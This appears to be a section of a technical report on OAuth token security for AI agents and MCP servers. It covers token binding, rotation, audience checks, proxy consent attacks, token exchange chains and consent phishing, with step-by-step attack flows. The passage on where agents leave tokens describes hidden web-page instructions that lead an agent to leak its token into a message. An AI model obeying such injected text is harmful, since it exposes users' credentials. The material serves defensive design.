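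The most recent case began with Context.ai, a small AI tool that an employee of the hosting company Vercel used. Vercel (2026) reports that an attacker who had compromised the tool took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to take over the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then reached internal systems and decrypted customers' environment variables, the settings where developers keep database passwords and keys for other services.

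Vercel describes a wider compromise of Context.ai's OAuth app for Google Workspace, which may have affected hundreds of users in many organisations. Its bulletin doesn't identify the credential that gave the attacker access to the employee's account, but it was most likely a token held by Context.ai. Vercel initially found a limited group of affected customers, then a few more. It did not report that variables customers had marked "sensitive" were compromised. It warned customers that deleting their projects wouldn't protect them, because the stolen secrets might still give access to their production systems. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

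### Two ways to bind a token to a key

A sender-constrained token works only with a private key held by the client. In September 2012, a month before the IETF published the bearer token standard, Tschofenig and Hunt (2012) were circulating *OAuth 2.0 Security*, a draft about "going beyond bearer tokens". That draft expired, but the IETF later standardised two ways to bind a token to a key, mutual TLS in 2020 and DPoP in 2023.

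#### Mutual TLS

In an ordinary encrypted connection, only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the client presents one too, and proves while the connection is being set up that it holds the matching private key. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, use this to bind a token:

1. The assistant connects to the authorization server with its certificate and requests a token.
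2. The authorization server hashes the certificate and puts the hash in the token, or in its own record of the token.
3. The assistant connects to the calendar with the same certificate and sends the token.
4. The calendar's server takes the certificate from the connection, hashes it and compares the result with the hash for that token. If they differ, it refuses the request.

The assistant can use a certificate it signed itself instead of one from a recognised authority, because the server only has to check that the program using the token is the one that obtained it. Each installed copy of a desktop program can therefore create its own certificate.

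Before the calendar's server receives the token, it has to decide whether to ask for a certificate, because the token is sent only after the connection is set up. Campbell and colleagues therefore expect an operator either to require certificates for everything on a server or to put the protected data at a separate address.

#### DPoP

DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, moves the proof from the connection to the request. The client generates a key pair and attaches a small signed statement, the *DPoP proof*, to its token request. The authorization server binds the new token to the public key in that proof. The client then needs a fresh proof for each request to the calendar:

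```
GET /events?week=next HTTP/1.1
Host: calendar.example
Authorization: DPoP q8Zr41mTYd
DPoP: (the signed proof)
```

Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify what the proof contains. Besides its type and signature algorithm, it has these fields:

| Field | Content | Misuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `jwk` | The client's public key | Using the token with another key |
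| `htm`, `htu` | The request's method and address, without the query | Using the proof at another address |
| `jti` | A unique identifier | Sending the same proof twice |
| `iat` | The time of creation | Using an old proof |
| `ath` | A hash of the access token | Using the proof with another token |
| `nonce` | A recent value from the server, if it supplied one | Preparing proofs in advance |

The server must make twelve checks, which amount to the following:

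- The request has exactly one DPoP header, which contains a well-formed statement of the right type with all the required fields.
- The signature uses an accepted public-key algorithm and verifies with the key in the proof. The proof must not contain the private key.
- The method and address match those of the request.
- The nonce is right, if the server issued one, and the proof is recent.
- The hash in the proof matches the token, and the key is the one the authorization server bound to that token.

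The server can refuse a reused proof only if it also stores the identifiers of recent proofs. Fett and colleagues leave this optional because a service may run on many machines that don't share memory.

The nonce protects against someone who can use the key temporarily but can't copy it. For example, a bank employee could sign proofs with future dates on a bank computer, then use them at home, outside the bank's audit controls. If the bank's server requires an unpredictable nonce, the prepared proofs won't work.

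### What key binding would have changed

The effect of binding in the four thefts depends on what the thief controlled:

| Theft | What the thief controlled | Likely effect of a key-bound token |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | A page in which Facebook's own software created the token | None. Facebook might have bound the token to the attacker's browser |
| GitHub, Heroku and Travis CI | For Heroku, a copy of its token database | The copied tokens are useless, unless the private key was there too |
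| Salesloft Drift | Part of the cloud environment in which Drift ran | Uncertain. The intruders might have copied the key or used it in place |
| Context.ai and Vercel | Context.ai's OAuth app, to an unknown extent | Useful only if the attacker had copied tokens without controlling the app |

The GitHub case, which the DPoP standard cites as a high-profile token theft, is the clearest example of an attack that binding tokens to a key could have stopped. Binding would have worked only if Heroku had kept its key outside the database.

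A hardware security module is a device that signs on request but never releases the key. It would have limited the Drift intruders, though they could still have had it sign while they had access. Lodderstedt and colleagues write in their best-practice document that such a module protects the token at least while the client is offline.

DPoP also has a gap that matters for companies such as Salesloft. The standard ties a confidential client's refresh token to the client's own credentials, not to the DPoP key, so that the client can change keys without losing its grants. Someone who steals both the refresh tokens and the client's secret can therefore get new access tokens bound to their own key. The client can avoid this by authenticating with a key in a hardware module instead of a secret that a program can read.

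### Costs and adoption

Mutual TLS leaves most of the work to server operators. Many websites use a proxy that decrypts connections and forwards the requests, so the proxy also has to forward the client's certificate in a header. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that the proxy must remove any such header that arrives from outside, or an attacker could supply someone else's certificate. Mutual TLS also works poorly for browser applications because browsers handle client certificates awkwardly.

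DPoP works in browsers and through proxies, but requires more work from the client's developers. The client must create and sign a new proof for every request, and should do so even when retrying after a network error. If the server requires a nonce that the client doesn't have, the first attempt fails and the client must retry. A server can avoid later failures by sending the next nonce with each successful reply. Requests can also fail if the client's and server's clocks differ, unless the server uses its own nonces to measure time.

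DPoP avoids some of the difficulty of OAuth 1.0. The client signs only the request's method and address, so neither side has to sort parameters or encode them twice, but the signature doesn't cover the body. The client signs with a private key, so the server can check a signature without holding a secret that could forge one.

RFC 9700 recommends bound access tokens but doesn't require them, and notes that performance or system design may rule them out. Adoption is clearest where someone could require it. According to WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026), the protocol behind the social network Bluesky requires DPoP. FAPI 2.0, a security profile used in banking, accepts either DPoP or mutual TLS. Requiring bound tokens is harder for a general-purpose provider with thousands of existing apps, because developers would have to change the code of every app before the provider could refuse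 bearer tokens.

### Expiry, rotation and revocation

Most systems without key binding limit the damage from theft by making tokens expire. An access token that lasts an hour is of little use to a thief who finds it in last week's logs. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) reports that Okta found 44,791 distinct signed tokens and 2,937 encrypted ones in data that malware had copied from 5,871 computers. Only 1,843 of them, about 4%, were still unexpired when the data was released in August 2026. Many were login session tokens and not OAuth access tokens, but whoever holds one can use it in the same way. The thieves may also have used some of the expired tokens while they were still valid.

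Short-lived access tokens move the risk to the refresh token, which can produce new ones for months and carries everything the user granted to the client. If a public client's refresh token isn't bound to a key, the authorization server must use *rotation*, in which each refresh token works only once. Suppose a thief copies the assistant's refresh token:

1. The thief sends the copied token to login.example, which gives him an access token and a new refresh token, and cancels the old one.
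2. The assistant later tries to use the old one.
3. The server recognises a cancelled token, so it knows that two parties hold copies. It can't tell which is honest.
4. It revokes the thief's new refresh token as well. The assistant has to ask the user for approval again.

If the assistant refreshes first, the thief triggers the alarm and the result is the same. But if a user tries the assistant once and forgets about it, nothing triggers the alarm, and the thief can keep refreshing. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that unused refresh tokens expire, but the thief's refreshes keep this one in use.

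Rotation can also cut off a legitimate agent. Two processes of the same agent may try to use a shared refresh token at the same moment, or the network may fail after the server cancels the old token but before the new one arrives, so the agent tries the old one again. In both cases the server receives a token that has already been used, which looks like theft. A user who is present can approve the connection again, but an agent running overnight has to wait until someone is available. Key-bound refresh tokens don't have to be single-use, so they suit long-running agents better.

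Revocation ends a grant early, and it takes effect at once if the resource server checks each token with the authorization server. But a resource server that verifies signed tokens by itself may keep accepting a revoked access token until it expires. Changing a password may not cut off a thief either, because RFC 9700 allows but doesn't require servers to revoke refresh tokens when a password changes. The thief also keeps anything already copied, which in three of the four thefts included credentials for other systems.

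### Where agents leave tokens

An ordinary OAuth app holds tokens for one or a few services, but an MCP host can accumulate tokens for a person's calendar, files, code and messages. Copies of these tokens can end up in several other places.

Configuration files are the most ordinary of these. Users often supply a local MCP server's credentials in the host's settings file:

```
{
  "mcpServers": {
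    "calendar": {
      "command": "calendar-server",
      "env": { "CALENDAR_TOKEN": "q8Zr41mTYd" }
    }
  }
}
```

The user has pasted in this credential, and it is usually long-lived because she won't want to paste in a new one every hour. Other programs running under her account, including MCP servers by other authors, can typically read the file. The file may also end up in backups, or in a shared code repository if a developer keeps it with a project.

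Tokens end up in logs because every request carries one in its bearer header. MCP bans tokens in URLs, which keeps them out of the most common kind of server log, but a developer who logs whole requests while debugging will still capture the header, and so will a monitoring tool between the client and the server. Lodderstedt and colleagues require resource servers to treat tokens as secrets and never store them in readable form.

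A token can leak through the model's *context*, the text it works from, which OAuth's designers had no reason to consider. The host can attach a token after the model has chosen a tool, so the model never needs to see it. This separation fails if the user pastes a key into the conversation, a tool expects one as an argument, or a coding agent prints its settings file while looking for an error. The host may then save the token in a transcript and send it to the model's provider again with each later step. An attacker could also hide instructions in a web page that get the model to copy the token into a message.

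Key binding would be valuable here because text that leaks from a conversation or a log usually contains the token without the private key. The key has to be in the operating system's protected storage, not in a file the agent can print. Key binding doesn't stop an attacker from getting the agent to misuse its own access, because the agent then makes the request itself and the host signs it as usual.

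Hosted token stores, such as those that agent platforms run, keep tokens off users' computers. They also put many customers' tokens in one place, as Heroku and Drift did. A single company can protect its store better than thousands of users can protect their laptops, and it can revoke all the tokens quickly. But one break-in affects every customer, and the store has to stay online while agents are working.

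Theft from users' computers is already common. In the August data, Okta judged 555 of the signed tokens likely to belong to AI services and found 24 working API keys for such services. The Hacker News also reports that Chrome now supports sessions bound to one device, which makes a copied session token useless on another computer. Desktop agents could protect their OAuth tokens in a similar way.

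### Key binding in MCP

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol still requires the client to send `Authorization: Bearer` with every request. Its list of underlying standards includes the bearer token standard but neither RFC 8705 nor RFC 9449. Tokens bound to a client certificate under RFC 8705 can still be sent with the `Bearer` scheme, but tokens bound to a key under RFC 9449 must use the `DPoP` scheme.

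Mutual TLS is compatible with MCP's requirement that clients send tokens in the bearer header, since the client sends a certificate-bound token in that header and proves possession of the key in the connection. DPoP uses its own header. A server that supports DPoP must refuse a DPoP-bound token sent as a bearer token, because a thief could otherwise skip the proof by using the bearer header. An MCP client that strictly follows the specification therefore can't use a DPoP-bound token at such a server. A server that doesn't support DPoP would probably accept the token, but without checking the key.

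Developers can still get part of the benefit without changing MCP servers. Fett and colleagues allow an authorization server to bind only a public client's refresh token to a key and issue ordinary bearer access tokens with it. A thief who copies the refresh token from a desktop agent can't use it without the key, and a stolen access token works only until it expires. The agent's host and the authorization server must both support DPoP.

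In MCP, the authorization server decides whether to issue a refresh token. A client seeking one should indicate this in its registration details, and may add the `offline_access` scope if the authorization server offers it. MCP servers should not request that scope, because they don't need the client to have a refresh token.

Contributors to MCP proposed a DPoP profile in late 2025, but the July authorization rules don't include it. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026), an individual draft by an engineer at eBay, is broader. It packs the credential and the proof together inseparably in one envelope, so that programs can use it over connections other than ordinary web requests, including MCP. It also lets a client change keys without interrupting its work. The May 2026 version expired on 20 November, and an individual draft has no standing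 as an IETF standard.

DPoP would also protect less in MCP than in many other interfaces. At a calendar service, reading events and deleting them may use different methods or addresses, so a proof for one doesn't work for the other. An MCP client sends all its tool calls to the same address with the same method, and names the tool in the body, which the proof doesn't cover. An attacker who captured both a token and a fresh proof for reading the calendar could attach them to a request to delete an event. To prevent this, an MCP server would have to reject every repeated `jti` value, a check the DPoP standard leaves optional, or the profile would have to add a hash of the body to the proof.

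## Passing authority through intermediaries and chains of agents

Key binding and short lifetimes make a token harder for an outsider to use, but they don't help when the program that rightfully holds the token uses it for the wrong person. MCP servers are exposed to this problem because many of them can access other services on behalf of many users at once.

### The confused deputy

The name for this problem comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory and let it write there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so it overwrote the billing records.

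The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use. Checking file names inside the compiler wouldn't have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have had good reason to write there. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

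Hardy's solution was the *capability*, a single object that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without access to the billing file cannot give the compiler a capability for it.

Like a capability, an OAuth token gives access to whoever holds it, but the request names the calendar or document separately. An MCP server that stores tokens for hundreds of users must therefore match each call to the right token. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research finding that MCP servers commonly reuse stored authorization regardless of who is calling. An agent can also become a confused deputy, for instance by following instructions hidden in a web page.

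The same mistake can occur with data that a server keeps between calls. MCP has no sessions, so a server that stores a shopping cart gives the client an identifier to send back with later calls. If the server accepts this identifier from anyone, an attacker who guesses it can change another user's cart. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from treating possession of the identifier as proof of identity and recommends storing each cart under the user ID from the verified token.

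### Tokens accepted by the wrong server

In OAuth, a server can become a confused deputy by accepting a token issued for another service. Suppose a company's authorization server, login.example, issues tokens for calendar.example and for a notes service that an outside supplier runs at notes.example. The user connects her assistant to the notes service, and the assistant sends it a signed token with these contents:

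```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "https://notes.example",
  "scope": "read",
  "exp": 1780003600
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the user, and `aud` identifies the audience. A dishonest supplier can copy this token and send it to calendar.example. The signature is genuine, the token hasn't expired, and the calendar also uses a scope called `read`. Only the audience is wrong, so a calendar server that doesn't check `aud` will return her events to the supplier.

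The authorization server can set the right audience for a token only if it knows where the client will use it. A scope usually describes the kind of access, such as reading, without naming the server that will receive the token. Some providers invented their own parameters to identify that server before *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, RFC 8707, 2020) standardised the `resource` parameter.

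A client can name several servers when it asks for approval and then request a separate token for each:

```
Authorization request:
  scope=calendar contacts
  resource=https://calendar.example
  resource=https://contacts.example

First token request:
  resource=https://calendar.example

Later request, with the refresh token:
  resource=https://contacts.example
```

The user approves once, and each access token works at one server. The refresh token still covers everything she approved.

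The client could also ask for one token that works at both servers, but Campbell and colleagues discourage this. Either server could then use the token at the other. The token would also carry every scope at every server:

rights = {calendar, contacts} × {calendar.example, contacts.example}

This gives four combinations, although the client needs only two. Where it can, the authorization server should remove scopes that a server has no use for.

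The address also has to be specific enough to identify a single server. A hosting company may run many customers' MCP servers at addresses such as `https://mcp.example.com/acme`. If a token's audience is only `https://mcp.example.com`, a server that receives the token can use it at another customer's server. Under the MCP specification, clients should therefore send the most specific address they can.

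The client should also check that the server it is talking to controls the address in the `resource` parameter. Otherwise, a malicious notes service could claim to be calendar.example and receive a token for the calendar.

#### When the authorization server ignores the parameter

RFC 8707 says that authorization servers "should" restrict a token's audience, but doesn't require them to. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires clients to send the `resource` parameter whether or not the authorization server supports it, but notes that the parameter binds tokens to their intended audience only when the server does.

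The IETF draft *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2026) notes that a server may ignore the `resource` parameter and issue a token that isn't restricted to any resource. The client has no standard way to find out, because RFC 8707 doesn't have the server confirm which resource it accepted. The draft would add the accepted resource to the token response, so that the client could discard an unsuitable token before sending it anywhere.

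Without that confirmation, protection depends on the servers that receive the tokens. An MCP server must reject a token that doesn't name it as the audience, unless it can otherwise verify that the token was meant for it. A strict server will refuse an unrestricted token, which prevents the user from connecting, but a lenient one will accept it and appear to work, so its developer may never notice the problem.

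A malicious server that receives an unrestricted token can use it at other services. The notes supplier can try the token at every service that trusts login.example, including older ones that don't follow MCP's rules. An audience check protects only the server that performs it, so the user also relies on checks by services she may not have thought about when she connected her notes.

Some authorization servers support the parameter but replace the address with an identifier that covers several services. According to the IETF draft, a client therefore can't reliably determine from a token's audience whether the token is valid for the intended resource.

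### Token passthrough

In the earlier calendar example, a small firm ran an MCP server that translated an assistant's requests into calls to the calendar company's interface. Suppose this server is at bridge.example. The simplest way to build it is to forward whatever token the assistant sends to the calendar company, a practice known as *token passthrough*.

MCP forbids this because it defeats the audience check. The token's audience is either the calendar or the firm's server, so one of them has to accept a token issued for the other. Once a server accepts tokens issued for other services, an attacker who has stolen one from another service may be able to use it on that server too.

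Model Context Protocol gives several other reasons for the ban:

- A client whose token works directly at the calendar can bypass the firm's server, along with any rate limits or monitoring there.
- The firm may be unable to read a token that the calendar company issued, and then it can't tell which client is calling.
- The calendar's logs may attribute requests to the wrong program, which makes an incident harder to investigate.
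- A firm that adds security controls later will find it easier if it has kept the tokens separate from the start.

If the firm obtains its own calendar tokens, it has to store one for each user, and that store may be as attractive to an attacker as Drift's. Passthrough avoids the store, although an intruder on the firm's server could still copy tokens as they arrived. Separate tokens also let the calendar company identify the firm's requests and cut off the firm after a break-in without disconnecting other programs.

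### One upstream identity for every client

Separate tokens don't prevent another confused deputy attack, which affects MCP servers that act as proxies for other services. Many services don't support dynamic registration, so the firm registers with the calendar company once, by hand. The firm's server uses the same identifier, `bridge`, for every assistant and every user.

The user first connects her own assistant through bridge.example. The firm's server sends her browser to login.example, where she approves `bridge`. To avoid asking her again, login.example stores a cookie in her browser recording that approval. The attack then proceeds as follows:

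1. The attacker registers his own client with bridge.example, giving attacker.example as its callback. He receives the identifier `k7`.
2. He gets the user to open this link, which contains a PKCE challenge he created:

```
https://bridge.example/authorize?response_type=code
  &client_id=k7
  &redirect_uri=https%3A%2F%2Fattacker.example%2Fcallback
  &code_challenge=(the attacker's challenge)
  &code_challenge_method=S256
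```

3. The firm's server redirects her browser to the calendar's authorization server under its own identifier:

```
https://login.example/authorize?response_type=code
  &client_id=bridge
  &redirect_uri=https%3A%2F%2Fbridge.example%2Fcallback
```

4. The authorization server finds the cookie, skips the approval page and returns a calendar code to bridge.example.
5. The firm's server exchanges that code for a calendar token. It then creates a code of its own and sends it to the callback registered for `k7`.
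6. The attacker redeems this code with his verifier. He now has a token for bridge.example, through which he can use the user's calendar.

The redirect URIs match exactly at both servers, PKCE succeeds, and each token has the correct audience. The attacker never obtains the calendar token, but the firm's server uses it for him. The user approved `bridge` on behalf of her assistant, but login.example can't distinguish her assistant's request from the attacker's.

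The firm's server can tell them apart, so MCP requires it to ask for consent itself. It keeps a list of the clients each user has approved and checks it before redirecting a user's browser to login.example. If `k7` isn't on the list, the server shows the user a page with the client's name, the calendar permissions and the callback address. In this attack, the page would show attacker.example as the callback address.

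Other sites must not be able to display the consent page inside a frame, or an attacker could trick the user into clicking the approve button. If the firm's server records consent in a cookie, the cookie must name the client. The server must set the cookie holding the `state` value for the redirect to login.example only after the user approves. If it set this cookie when the page opened, an attacker could bypass the page by sending her browser a crafted authorization request.

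Model Context Protocol notes that the attack still works on proxies that support dynamic registration, which MCP has deprecated. Moving to client ID metadata documents wouldn't stop the attack if the proxy accepted documents from unknown domains, because the attacker could publish a valid document on attacker.example and follow the same steps. MCP's July authorization rules require consent for each "dynamically registered client", which doesn't cover every form of the attack. The best-practices guide has proxies record every `client_id` a user approves, and developers should follow that broader rule.

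### Faults where two flows meet

A proxy runs two authorization flows for each connection, one with the assistant and one with the calendar company. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers and found two ways in which developers fail to protect the second flow, one in 12 servers and the other in 7.

Some proxies require PKCE from the assistant but don't use it themselves when they contact the upstream service. MCP's PKCE rule covers MCP clients, but the proxy is an ordinary OAuth client at login.example, where PKCE may be recommended but not required.

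This leaves the proxy open to code injection, like any website that relies on its client secret alone. An attacker who obtains the user's calendar code before the proxy redeems it can submit the code in his own session at bridge.example and gain access to her calendar. PKCE between his client and the proxy doesn't prevent this, because he started that flow himself.

The other fault concerns where a proxy stores the assistant's callback address. The proxy needs this address when the browser returns from login.example. Some developers put it in the `state` value of the upstream request, encoded but unsigned:

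```
state = BASE64URL({
  "client_id": "day-assistant",
  "redirect_uri": "https://assistant.example/callback"
})
```

BASE64URL is only an encoding, so anyone can decode `state` and change it. The attacker starts a flow, takes the proxy's link to login.example, and replaces the callback in `state` with his own. He then sends the link to the user, who sees a genuine approval page. login.example returns her to the proxy's correct callback, but the proxy decodes the altered `state` and sends its authorization code to attacker.example. Zhou and colleagues found this flaw in a server that let agents manage projects and database migrations, where it could lead to account takeover.

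Exact matching doesn't catch this because the authorization server at login.example compares only the proxy's own callback, and the proxy checked the assistant's callback before redirecting the browser. Zhou and colleagues recommend using a random `state` value and keeping the callback in a record on the proxy's server. The proxy should also tie the record to the user's browser session. Otherwise an attacker could start a flow, leave the value unchanged, and have the user complete the flow.

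### Exchanging tokens along a chain

A proxy can reach one more service by asking for browser approval, but this becomes impractical if each agent in a long chain must do it. With *token exchange*, a server can trade the token it received for a new one that suits the next server. The IETF standardised this method in 2020 as RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. It distinguishes two kinds of authority that the new token can express.

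In *impersonation*, the new token identifies only the user, so the receiving server can't detect that another program is acting for her. In *delegation*, the token identifies both the user and the program acting on her behalf.

A program asks for delegation by sending a *subject token*, which represents the user, and an *actor token*, which represents the program that will act for the user. If it sends only the subject token, the result is impersonation. The authorization server decides whether to issue a token that names both parties.

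#### A flight booked through two agents

Suppose a user asks a travel agent, here a program at travel.example, to arrange a trip. It hands the flight to a booking agent at booking.example, which calls an airline's interface. All of them trust one authorization server, auth.example. The user approves the request in the travel company's app, and the app sends the travel agent this token (issuer and expiry omitted):

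```
{
  "aud": "https://travel.example",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "scope": "flights.search flights.book hotels.book",
  "may_act": { "sub": "https://travel.example" }
}
```

The optional `may_act` field states that the travel agent may act for the user. The travel agent can't forward this token, because its audience is travel.example. It authenticates to auth.example and asks for another one (encoding omitted for readability):

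```
POST /token
Host: auth.example

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&resource=https://booking.example
&scope=flights.search flights.book
&subject_token=(the token from the app)
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=(a token identifying travel.example)
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
```

The new token leaves out hotels and records the travel agent in an `act` field, short for "actor":

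```
{
  "aud": "https://booking.example",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "scope": "flights.search flights.book",
  "act": { "sub": "https://travel.example" }
}
```

The booking agent finds a flight and makes a similar exchange before it contacts the airline:

```
{
  "aud": "https://airline.example",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "scope": "flights.book",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://booking.example",
    "act": { "sub": "https://travel.example" }
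  }
}
```

The outer `act` names the program now acting for the user, and the inner one names the program before it. In this example, the permissions shrink from three to two to one because each agent requested fewer than it had and the authorization server granted each request.

#### What the standard leaves open

RFC 8693 doesn't require a new token to carry fewer rights than the old one. It only suggests using scopes and short lifetimes to limit abuse, and leaves the rest to the authorization server's policy. If the travel agent had asked to keep `hotels.book`, the server could have granted it. The standard also has no field that limits how many more agents may join the chain.

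The airline has little evidence that the recorded chain is true. The nested `act` fields are statements by auth.example, and the token contains no signatures from the travel agent or the booking agent. If auth.example makes a mistake or an attacker takes it over, the airline has nothing else to check the chain against. The chain also omits the user's request, so the airline can't tell whether the booking agent chose the flight she wanted.

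Jones and colleagues also say that a server must base its access decisions on the token's main fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as "informational only". If the airline distrusts travel.example, an earlier actor, it can log that travel.example took part in the request but can't refuse the booking because of it. Instead, auth.example would have to enforce such a rule when the booking agent requests its token.

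Revocation doesn't automatically pass down the chain either. An exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, and the standard leaves it to each deployment to pass on a revocation. Suppose every token lasts an hour, and the user withdraws the travel agent's access just after it has exchanged her token. The booking agent can exchange its token shortly before it expires, and the new token for the airline lasts another hour. The airline could accept requests for almost two hours after the user withdrew access, and each additional agent could add another hour. The authorization server can prevent these extensions by giving each new token no more time than the old one had left. Shorter lifetimes also reduce the delay, and the standard's example uses a token that lasts one minute.

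Token exchange can also make a token theft worse. The standard lets each authorization server decide whether programs must authenticate before an exchange. If a server doesn't require this, anyone who steals one token can trade it for tokens at other services.

Implementers don't yet record delegation chains consistently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing standards define no common way to represent actors across different kinds of token or to state what type of entity an actor is, and it proposes one. Other IETF drafts on agents include *AI-Auth* (2026).

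### What A2A requires

A2A is the protocol that deals most directly with one agent handing work to another, but it doesn't specify a chain of authority. Under its May 2025 specification, the calling agent gets credentials outside the protocol and sends them in each request's headers, and the receiving agent must authenticate every request.

Version 1.0 has more detailed rules about access to tasks, the units of work that agents exchange. According to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) by AGNTCY, an open-source project for connecting agents, the receiving agent must check authorization for every operation. A caller that lists tasks receives only those it is allowed to see. When a caller asks to read, cancel or follow a task, the agent must check access before any lookup that could reveal whether the task exists.

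*What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists several changes that follow OAuth's corrections. Agent cards can no longer offer the implicit or password flows, and they can indicate that a server requires PKCE. The new version also adds a flow in which the user approves access on a second device, which suits agents that can't open a browser. Agents can verify a card's signature, which establishes who signed the card but not how the agent it describes will behave.

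A task can also pause until the caller supplies further authorization. In the flight example, the booking agent could stop before paying and ask for a new credential. But as AGNTCY notes, A2A doesn't define what this permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it.

Vendors have to fill this gap themselves. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, has its gateway reply that the task needs authorization. The caller then supplies a second access token in the body of its message. Another vendor's agent may not support this format. A token in a message body is also more likely than one in a header to end up in a task history or a model's context.

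A2A also lets agents work together without sharing their plans or tools. The travel agent can therefore receive a finished booking with no indication that the booking agent passed part of the task to another agent. This lets a company keep its methods private, but a user can't rely on A2A to find out which programs used her authority.

### Approval by an employer's identity provider

In the flight example, every party trusted one authorization server. Separate companies usually have their own, but they may share an *identity provider*, the system an employer's staff use to log in to many services.

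With ordinary OAuth, an employee's assistant connects directly to her calendar service. Her employer's identity provider may log her in to both, but it isn't involved in the connection between them. Administrators may not know the connection exists, and the employer's login rules don't apply to it. The employee may also have to approve each new connection in a browser.

Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, describe a way to bring the identity provider into the process. The method, known as ID-JAG or Cross-App Access, combines token exchange with an existing standard for trading signed statements for tokens. For the calendar, it works as follows:

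1. The employee logs in to the assistant through her employer's identity provider, at idp.example. The assistant receives a signed statement of who she is.
2. The assistant sends this statement to the identity provider and asks for permission to connect to the calendar.
3. The identity provider checks the employer's policy. If it allows this employee to use this assistant with the calendar, it issues a signed grant.
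4. The assistant presents the grant to the calendar's authorization server, which already trusts the identity provider for logins. That server verifies the signature and issues an ordinary access token.

The grant might contain the following:

```
{
  "iss": "https://idp.example",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "https://login.example",
  "client_id": "day-assistant",
  "scope": "calendar.read",
  "exp": 1780000300
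}
```

Its audience is the calendar's authorization server, so the assistant can't use it to read events directly. The calendar company still decides which permissions to put in the access token.

MCP supports this arrangement through an optional extension called enterprise-managed authorization. An administrator can approve an assistant once for the whole staff, so employees don't have to judge approval pages themselves. The extension also makes the attack on shared upstream identities harder, because an attacker's client would need the identity provider's permission and couldn't rely on a cookie in the user's browser.

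This convenience depends on the employer setting careful policies. Under a broad policy, an assistant can gain access to an employee's calendar without her deciding to allow it. An attacker who takes over the identity provider could issue grants for every service that trusts it. The method also works only if the calendar company has agreed to accept grants from that identity provider, which is more likely for business accounts than for personal ones.

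The grant covers only the connection between the assistant and the calendar. If the assistant passes the task to another agent, that agent needs its own authorization, which raises the same problems with token exchange. An administrator can stop an assistant from getting new grants by blocking it at the identity provider, but the calendar may still accept existing access tokens until they expire.

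## What users consent to and how scopes express it

Whether an administrator or the user approves a connection, the token records the permission as a list of scopes, such as `calendar.read` in the calendar example. OAuth specifies how clients and servers exchange scopes, but each service defines what its scopes mean.

### Labels that each service defines

In the 2012 standard, Hardt defined a scope value as a list of case-sensitive strings, separated by spaces and "defined by the authorization server". Their order doesn't matter, and each string adds to the access requested. The server may grant less than the client asked for, but must then tell the client what it granted. If the client names no scope, the server either applies a default or refuses the request.

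While the working group was drafting the standard, Hammer-Lahav asked it to choose between no scope parameter, a parameter without a fixed format, and a space-separated list. The group chose the space-separated list, which many services already used. One of the drawbacks he had listed was that this option "doesn't go far enough to actually achieve interoperability".

A client can request a scope without being able to tell what it covers. `read` may cover one folder at one service and a whole account at another. An assistant looking for a free afternoon for its user needs only the times when she is busy. But if `calendar.read` is the narrowest scope on offer, it also gets the title, guests and notes of every event. Services have some reason to keep scopes few and broad, because each one needs a description on the approval page and a check in the server's code.

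Many people don't read permission descriptions. In 2012, Felt, Ha and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions when installing an Android app. The installation screen, like an OAuth consent screen, listed the permissions above a button to approve them.

A grant can also outlast its purpose. The assistant's refresh token still works after the assistant has found the free afternoon. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026), an individual IETF draft, points out that OAuth's revocation standard cancels one token at a time. The user has no standard way to withdraw everything she approved for one task, because OAuth doesn't record which task a token was for.

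### The Google Docs worm

On 3 May 2017, many Gmail users received an invitation to open a Google Doc, often from someone they knew. The link led to Google's real approval page, where an app called "Google Docs" asked for access. Zdrnja (2017), in *OAUTH phishing against Google Docs*, published the request, which asked for these two scopes (decoded here):

```
scope=https://mail.google.com/
      https://www.googleapis.com/auth/contacts
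```

The first permission gave full access to the user's mailbox and the second to her contacts. If she approved, the app sent her contacts the same invitation. The app's name was false, but a user could discover this only by clicking the name to see the developer's details.

This is *consent phishing*, in which an attacker tricks a user into approving a genuine request from a malicious client. The worm's author had registered the client, its callback matched the registered one, and users logged in at the real Google. A second login factor wouldn't have helped, because users would have completed that step themselves.

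Google's *Protecting you against phishing* (2017) reported that the worm affected fewer than 0.1% of users. SecurityWeek put the number at more than a million. Google said the worm accessed contact information, but the permission it requested covered the whole mailbox, so the worm's author could have copied mail as well.

André DeMarre had warned the OAuth working group about this attack in October 2011. He imagined a client registered as "Google, Inc." and predicted that it could spread through its victims' accounts, "becoming a sort of worm". He thought OAuth 2.0 made the attack easier because the attacker no longer needed a request token and only had to distribute a link.

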